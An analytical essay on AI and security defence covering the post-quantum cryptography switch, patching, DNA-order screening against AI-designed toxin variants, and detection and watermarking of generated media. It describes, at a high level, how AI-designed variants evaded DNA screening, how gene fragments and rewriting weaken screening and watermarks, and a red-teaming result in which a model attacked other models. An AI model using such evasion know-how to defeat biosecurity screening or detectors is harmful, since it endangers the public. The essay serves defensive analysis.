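The developer of an open-weight model can try to make it less useful to attackers before releasing it. The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came out in October. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). This one measure therefore doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%.

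But the previous model had scored 33%. The new one would have gained 57.5 points without the removal, which took away 9.5 of them, or about a sixth. Most of the improvement probably came from general skill at programming and reasoning, which a developer can't remove without making the model worse at ordinary work. Moonshot published the weights on November 4, and anyone who has them can try to train the missing knowledge back in. The removal may slow down less skilled attackers, but it is unlikely to add many months to the head start against a well-funded group.

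### Cryptography

In cryptography the defence existed before the threat, but most organisations hadn't finished installing it.

Public-key cryptography lets two computers agree on a secret key over an open network and check each other's identity. Its security depends on mathematical problems that people believe take too much computation to solve. Quantum computers use quantum physics to do some calculations much faster, and a large enough one could solve the problems behind most older systems. Cryptographers therefore developed post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematics, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its first standards for it in August 2024.

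In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. They don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and the companies don't consider them an immediate threat to the public. The companies told the US government before making the announcement, and they are withholding their methods.

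Two days earlier, experts quoted in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) had said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Nobody has publicly shown a practical attack since, but the experts were relying on public evidence, which did not yet include everything the companies and the government knew.

The replacement was therefore available more than two years before the announcement. It was designed to resist quantum computers, but it also protects against these new weaknesses because it uses different mathematics. The switch to it was slow, and several organisations have since moved their deadlines.

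| Organisation | Earlier deadline | Current deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US federal government | 2035 | 2030 |
| Cloudflare | 2029 | End of 2027 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Several years away | First half of 2027 |

*NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the federal deadline moved earlier in 2026, before the announcement. On December 2, the US National Security Agency (NSA) called for faster action, and a day later Cloudflare (2026) brought its date forward, citing research accelerated by AI. Eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the government's call in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). If Cloudflare can save two years once it considers the work urgent, much of the earlier delay was probably due to the work's low priority.

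The switch to post-quantum cryptography is further along in some parts of a connection than in others. According to GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026), 73% of human connections to Cloudflare's network already use post-quantum methods to agree on a key. That figure doesn't cover the separate link from Cloudflare to the website's own server. The connections still use older methods to prove the website's identity. Post-quantum signatures are larger and would slow down the start of each connection, so engineers are developing a more compact kind of certificate. Cloudflare aims to be ready to issue these certificates by the end of March 2027, but it also needs approval before Chrome will trust them.

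Being late does different damage in each part. An attacker can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once an attack exists, so messages sent before the switch stay at risk. To forge a website's identity, the attacker needs a working attack at the time of the connection, and switching before then is soon enough. For confidential data the condition, which cryptographers know as Mosca's inequality, is

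years until a practical attack ≥ years to complete the switch + years the data must stay secret

Suppose a clinic needs three years to switch to new encryption and its records must stay secret for ten. It is safe only if a practical attack on its current encryption is at least 13 years away. If one arrives in five years, an eavesdropper who recorded a file today could read it five years too early, even if the clinic switched tomorrow. Software patching doesn't have this problem, because a patch installed before the first attack is always in time.

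Some systems will take much longer than three years to switch. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, points out that an intelligence agency or a military command may have to keep equipment running for decades. The NSA's advice includes listing where an organisation uses public-key cryptography and deciding what to do about equipment that nobody can update. Organisations that haven't made this list can't estimate how long their switch will take.

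The new standards may not be permanent either. In November, Anthropic shared separate results on lattices, the mathematics behind two of the main post-quantum standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers who review such discoveries, found that the new method would need a large quantum computer and vastly more computation than the best known attacks, which are themselves far beyond practical reach. But the group thinks it reasonable to expect improvements soon, and doesn't yet know whether these will matter in practice.

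The group recommends continuing the switch, because a much smaller quantum computer would be enough to break the older systems. It also encourages organisations to combine methods based on different mathematics and to build systems in which they can quickly replace any one method, an ability called crypto-agility. This shortens the time needed to install a defence that nobody has chosen yet, and developing it seems wiser than relying on any particular algorithm. Without it, replacement can be slow, as it was for the fingerprinting method MD5.

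The two companies' decision to test their models for these abilities is defensible. They argue that other laboratories are making progress too and that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time. Their own experience supports the first point, because they made similar discoveries separately within months of each other, and a third company could do the same. By announcing their discoveries, the companies also told rivals that there is something to find. That drawback was hard to avoid, since few organisations would have acted quickly without a public reason.

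### The long run and the transition

Anthropic expects defenders to gain in the end, because developers will use AI to catch flaws before they release their software. This expectation is reasonable because a developer can examine unreleased source code, which attackers usually can't see, and can run the same kinds of search that attackers would. Each fix also protects every user who installs it.

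Firefox shows why this could take a long time. Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in it, and a few months later Mythos Preview helped Mozilla find 271 more in a newer version. The first search had left most of the discoverable flaws in place. Each new model may find flaws that the last one missed, so defenders have to repeat the search with each generation, and each time they need another head start. If later models found steadily fewer flaws in well-maintained programs, that would be strong evidence for Anthropic's view. The figures from 2026 don't yet show this decline.

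Repairing only some of a system's flaws also protects it less than one might expect. Suppose a system contains 20 serious flaws that an attacker's AI could find, and each is equally likely to have been repaired, independently of the others.

| Chance that each flaw has been repaired | Chance that at least one remains |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9999% |
| 95% | 64% |
| 99% | 18% |
| 99.9% | 2% |

Most of the protection comes from the last few repairs. Defenders could spend years fixing the great majority of flaws and still leave attackers a way in, with security improving sharply only after that. One remaining flaw doesn't guarantee a successful attack, because a well-run network has other defences, but the risk it leaves is a reason to expect the benefits late.

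The transition mainly harms people who install patches slowly or run equipment that nobody can update. Society can recover from most cyberattacks and learn from them, which makes the long-run argument more persuasive here than for an AI takeover. It is less persuasive for attacks on hospitals or power grids, where people could die before the situation improved.

Some measures can reduce the harm whether or not a particular flaw has been patched. Anthropic recommends requiring a second proof of identity at login, using safer default settings and keeping detailed logs to help staff detect intruders. Maintainers need more paid help, and Anthropic has begun supporting an open-source foundation that helps them handle flaw reports. Automatic updates would do the most for organisations like the average hospital, but a hospital has to be sure that an update won't stop a medical device from working.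 Testing for this takes time and staff, which an AI doesn't supply by finding more flaws.

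## DNA-order screening and detection of generated media

Hospitals are slow to patch software partly because each one has to test and install every update itself. Companies that make DNA to order have an easier problem because they can check each order before making anything, and one update to a screening program covers every customer of every company that uses it. AI-generated text, images and video don't pass through a similar central point where they can all be checked.

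In both fields, defenders built tools to recognise what they had already seen, and new AI systems then produced something different. DNA screening software caught up with the design tools of the time in less than a year, but media detectors mostly haven't.

### Toxins that screening missed

Screening software compares each DNA order with known sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins, so it relies on dangerous sequences resembling known ones. AI protein-design tools can change a protein's sequence considerably while keeping its predicted structure much the same. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* compares this to paraphrasing a sentence.

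In autumn 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann used openly available tools to design thousands of variants of the toxin ricin on a computer. Nearly all passed screening at four DNA companies, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper. When the researchers brought a paper on the work to a workshop, the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council advised them not to distribute it.

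The Microsoft Research team handled its discovery as security researchers handle a "zero-day", a software flaw that nobody has patched yet. *When AI Meets Biology* (2025) describes ten months of confidential work with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers to measure the problem and develop patches. The team published only once the patches were in wide use. Even then, it kept the sensitive data and code with a non-profit organisation that checks who is asking for them and why.

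*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Science*, October 2025) reported the results. Before the patches, the four screening tools differed greatly in performance, and one missed more than 75% of the potential toxins. Afterwards, the tools flagged an average of 97% of the designs that seemed most likely to work.

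Nobody made these toxins, so "most likely to work" was a computer's prediction. A later laboratory study with harmless proteins suggests that the design tools may not be able to change a protein enough to evade the patched software and still keep it working. If so, the 3% overstates how many working toxins would get through.

In July 2026, much of the same team tested whether ordering a gene in pieces would get around the patches (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*). They found that two of the four patched tools reliably caught pieces as short as 50 nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA) without further changes. The other two did worse but improved after upgrades. On a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, the four tools still ranged from about 0.5 to 0.8 on 50-nucleotide pieces.

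The test was somewhat easy because it included only designs that at least three of the four tools had already flagged when whole. It shows that cutting up a detectable design doesn't usually hide it, but it didn't measure how the tools handle designs that are hard to detect even when whole.

Better protein-design tools would be a bigger problem for screening. The less a design resembled a known sequence, the less often screening software flagged it, and Wittmann and colleagues expect existing software to become ineffective if AI can design working proteins that bear very little resemblance to natural ones. Current models seem largely unable to do this. If they become able to, screeners would need software that predicts what a sequence does instead of checking what it resembles, and nobody has a version ready to deploy.

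DNA-order screening has a capability window like those in alignment research. AI reaches the help threshold when it can recognise a harmful function in an unfamiliar sequence, and the danger threshold when it can design such a sequence. *Beyond sequence similarity*, a May 2026 proposal for function-based screening, suggests AI can reach the first because physics and chemistry greatly limit which proteins work, and a model can learn those limits. But learning them might also make a model better at designing proteins, so it isn't obvious which threshold comes first. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* describes a current screening system. Its developers think screening may prevent widespread access to credible pandemic agents for many years, though they expect protein design to undermine it gradually.

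### How many companies have to screen

The patches protect only against orders placed with companies that screen. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a strategy from a US think tank, counts roughly 200 companies worldwide that make gene-length DNA. Leading companies have screened voluntarily for more than a decade, but many others screen badly or not at all. The team behind the strategy once had a short fragment of the Ebola genome delivered to a shared office, and nobody asked them any questions.

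A simple model shows why partial coverage helps so little. Suppose a malicious buyer can't tell which companies screen, picks three at random and tries them in turn. A company that refuses tells nobody. Screening stops the buyer only if all three refuse, and the chance of that is

(share of companies that screen × share of dangerous orders they detect)³

| Companies that screen | Buyer stopped, 50% detection | Buyer stopped, 97% detection |
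|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.6% | 11% |
| 80% | 6.4% | 47% |
| 100% | 12.5% | 91% |

At 20% coverage, even much better software makes hardly any difference. IFP reached a similar conclusion with a more detailed model, in which patchy screening achieved almost nothing and the benefits rose quickly once coverage passed 50–60%. It recommends coverage of more than 80% by 2030.

If companies reported refused orders, and the first refusal led to an investigation that stopped the buyer, screening's chance of success at 80% coverage and 97% detection would rise from 47% to 78%. But all these figures assume that the buyer can't tell which companies screen orders, because a buyer who knew of one that didn't would order from it.

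Screening DNA orders includes checking who the customer is, and AI has made that check much cheaper. In a study that IFP cites, AI assistance cut the cost from $14.04 to $1.18 per customer and was at least as accurate as a human reviewer. Low cost alone probably won't persuade every company to screen, because the company pays for screening while everyone else benefits.

### The rules came later than the patches

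*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes US practice as a series of reactive steps that began after scientists built poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | Microsoft researchers find that AI-designed variants pass screening |
| April 2024 | The US makes buying from companies that screen a condition of federal research funding |
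| May 2025 | An executive order tells agencies to revise or replace those rules |
| October 2025 | The *Science* paper appears, with patches already in wide use |
| November 5, 2026 | The White House issues a new national policy |
| October 2027 | The policy takes full effect |

The patches took about ten months. The White House issued the new rules 15 months after the executive order's deadline, and they will take full effect about four years after the discovery.

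The new U.S. rules on DNA screening are considerably stricter than the old ones. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone with federal life-sciences funding will have to buy DNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers and check every order of 50 nucleotides or more with software that NIST has tested. The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in a customer's own laboratory. New machines will have to refuse any job that approved software hasn't authorised. A researcher who breaks the rules could lose federal funding for up to five years.

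The policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. It also leaves out the many benchtop machines already in use, as Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on *Science*'s coverage. In the same report, Drew Endy of Stanford University doubts that NIST will get the money to do so much work so quickly. Certifying suppliers is also in tension with IFP's advice to keep attackers guessing, because researchers need to know which suppliers have certificates, and a public list would help attackers work out which don't.

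Bills in both houses of Congress could extend screening to the rest of the market. American DNA manufacturers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter supporting compulsory screening (FAI, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026). The UK, the EU and New Zealand are working on their own rules. About 25% of the world's suppliers of gene-length DNA are in the United States, 33% in China and 11% in the EU, so compulsory screening in all three would cover about 69%.

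US rules can also influence companies abroad. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects access to the American market to encourage screening elsewhere without a treaty. At least one German supplier has already adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US grants.

The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio has made DNA screening one of its main causes. Writing on its behalf in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) say that AI agents may have made many current screening protocols inadequate without further patches. They accept that screening could become less robust than they had hoped, and say they would then give it lower priority. As far as they know, nobody works full-time on securing benchtop DNA synthesizers.

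### Detectors of generated text and images

OpenAI released a classifier for AI-written text in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT. In the company's own tests, it recognised only 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. OpenAI withdrew the classifier that July because of its low accuracy.

Generated text is hard to detect because a short passage contains little evidence of where it came from, anyone can edit it, and developers train language models to write like people. Images, audio and video contain far more data, and a generator can leave traces in it that people don't notice. Detectors trained to find these traces often did very well in the laboratory.

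*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) tested how well deepfake detectors work on fakes that people had encountered. It collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images from social media and from users of a detection service, covering 88 websites and 52 languages. The AUROC scores of leading open-source detectors were 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on earlier benchmarks. Commercial detectors did better, but none matched human forensic analysts.

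Some of this gap came from insufficient tuning. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) more carefully tuned a simple older method that had done badly on this benchmark. Its accuracy rose by 18 percentage points to 81%, just below the best commercial detector's 82%.

A detector that is right 82% of the time isn't accurate enough for a large platform. Suppose the platform checks a million images, of which 1% are fake, and the detector is equally accurate on real and fake ones. The detector would catch 8,200 fakes but wrongly flag 178,200 real images, so about 96% of its warnings would be false. A journalist checking one suspicious video could still use such a detector's result as one piece of evidence.

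Results from 2026 show the same weakness. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026), a survey published in September, lists a detector that scores around 99% on two controlled datasets but 80–81% on a collection of real-world fakes. *VendorBench-100* (2026) reviews studies in which image detectors did much worse on generators they hadn't trained on, and on images that had been resized or recompressed. Ordinary online sharing resizes and recompresses images, so a fake can become harder to detect without anyone trying to hide it.

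*Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) proposes a detector that its developers keep updating as new generators appear. But each update has to wait until someone has collected enough examples from the new generator.

### Marks that the generator adds

Watermarking avoids this delay, because the generator itself puts a hidden pattern in its output. One common method for text works like this:

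1. Before the model chooses each token, a secret key divides the possible tokens into two halves, one of them "marked". The division changes from token to token.
2. The model slightly favours marked tokens when several would fit.
3. Someone with the key later counts the marked tokens. Ordinary writing should contain about 50%.

For a text of n tokens, the detector calculates how far the count is above what chance would produce:

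z = (marked tokens − n ÷ 2) ÷ (√n ÷ 2)

If 140 of 200 tokens are marked, z is about 5.7, and fewer than one in ten million human texts would score that high by chance. If somebody rewrites the passage and changes three-quarters of the tokens, about 110 would be marked, z would fall to 1.4, and roughly 9% of human texts would score as high.

This count stays just as reliable when models become more humanlike, so a watermark doesn't go out of date the way a trained detector does. But watermarking requires the generator's maker to cooperate, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave the watermark out.

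Another approach is a provenance record, a digitally signed note attached to a file that states where the file came from and how it was edited. AI companies can attach these records to generated images, and camera makers can do the same for genuine photographs.

| Method | Does the generator's maker have to cooperate? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Trained detector | No | Misses new generators and altered files |
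| Watermark | Yes | Editing can weaken it, and some generators won't add it |
| Provenance record on generated media | Yes | Easy to remove, for instance with a screenshot |
| Provenance record on genuine media | No, but camera and software makers do | A missing record proves little until most genuine media carry one |

The EU now requires some of this cooperation. Since August 2, 2026, companies have had to label deepfakes and put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, an account of a deal reached in May, gives December 2 as the start of the watermarking duty, probably because systems already on the market got a grace period. The duty is too recent for anyone to know how much generated content carries a mark that people can still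 detect after the content has spread online. It will do least to stop people who set out to deceive, since they can choose a generator that doesn't comply.

NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, Google DeepMind's proof of concept for watermarking AI-generated proteins without impairing their function. A DNA synthesis company could use such a watermark to tell which tool produced a design. It has the same limit as media watermarks, because a malicious designer would use a tool that doesn't add one.

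### The ban on nudification apps

Detecting fakes does little to help the victims of "nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude. The image humiliates the person even if everyone knows it is fake. Preventing that harm means stopping the generator from making the image.

The EU banned AI nudification tools well after they had spread. The DeepNude app was already generating nudes in 2019. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) recounts that Elon Musk's chatbot Grok caused global outrage in 2026 by producing non-consensual nudes. Negotiators agreed on the ban in May as part of a package of amendments to the AI Act. ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools* (2026) reports that the EU signed the law on July 8 and that it came into force on July 27. The ban has applied since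 December 2.

Seven months from agreement to application is fast for European law. But this law came more than seven years after the first well-known app, and outrage over Grok seems to have done more to bring it about than any forecast.

The ban covers AI systems made for this purpose. It also covers systems placed on the market without reasonable measures to prevent it, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). The second part matters more for timing because it requires the makers of general image generators to build in protection before they release their next model, so regulators don't have to wait for a new app to cause harm. The ban can't remove open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

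### Why DNA screening did better

The contrast between DNA screening and media detection is smaller than it looks from the headline numbers. DNA screening's 97% was measured on designs that the researchers made themselves, and media detectors also score around 99% on controlled datasets. In practice, DNA screening also has serious gaps. IFP reports that screening across the industry proved inadequate against a determined buyer in several unpublished tests, mainly because so many companies screen poorly or not at all. Repair went better in biology, where defenders found a new weakness, fixed most of it and distributed the fix before anyone is known to have exploited it.

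Four conditions might explain this.

| Condition | DNA screening | Media detection | Evidence that it explains the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders have the generator before the public | No, the tools were open | Yes for OpenAI's text classifier | Evidence against |
| There are few points to protect | About 200 gene-length suppliers | Any website, phone or messaging app | Fairly good |
| Defenders can distribute fixes quickly | Patches in about ten months | Possible, but new generators keep appearing | Partial |
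| Attackers can't test against the detector | Mostly true | Often false | Conjecture |

Microsoft's researchers got ahead on DNA-order screening because they looked for the problem early and kept quiet about it. Early access can't explain their lead, since they used tools that anyone could download. OpenAI had its own language model before anyone else and still couldn't build a good detector for its output. Early access probably helps when a generator leaves recognisable traces, but these two cases don't show it.

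The explanation based on the number of points to protect has better support. Microsoft's team could talk to the leading DNA companies and the makers of their screening software, and updating a few programs was enough to deploy the patches. A DNA company can also tolerate some false alarms because it can hold a suspicious order and ask the customer about it, whereas a platform can't question the people behind 178,200 genuine images flagged by mistake. Still, a few large platforms carry much of the world's media, so they would be natural places to install a detector if one were accurate enough.

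Distributing fixes quickly clearly helped in biology, where defenders found the weaknesses that the design tools of 2023 exposed in DNA-order screening, fixed them, and installed the fixes. A company that runs a fake-media detector as an online service can also update it easily. Keeping the detector effective is harder, because an update trained on today's fakes may not work on next month's.

The most plausible of the untested explanations is that attackers can test against media detectors more easily than against DNA-order screening. A DNA buyer has to give a name and address with every order and risks being reported to the police, whereas anyone can run an open-source media detector on a thousand versions of a fake and publish one that passes. OpenAI's red-teaming supports the general idea, since GPT-5.5 attacked other models much more successfully when it could test its drafts first. But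 no published study compares the same DNA or media detector with and without this kind of access, and some DNA screening software is also open source. Compression alone also gets many fakes past detectors, without any testing.

A fifth difference, which may matter as much as the other four, is that a redesigned toxin has to work in a living body, while a fake video only has to convince the person watching it. The more a designer changes a toxin to avoid detection, the more likely it is to stop working. The laboratory study with harmless proteins supports this explanation for current design tools, but screening's advantage will shrink as those tools improve.
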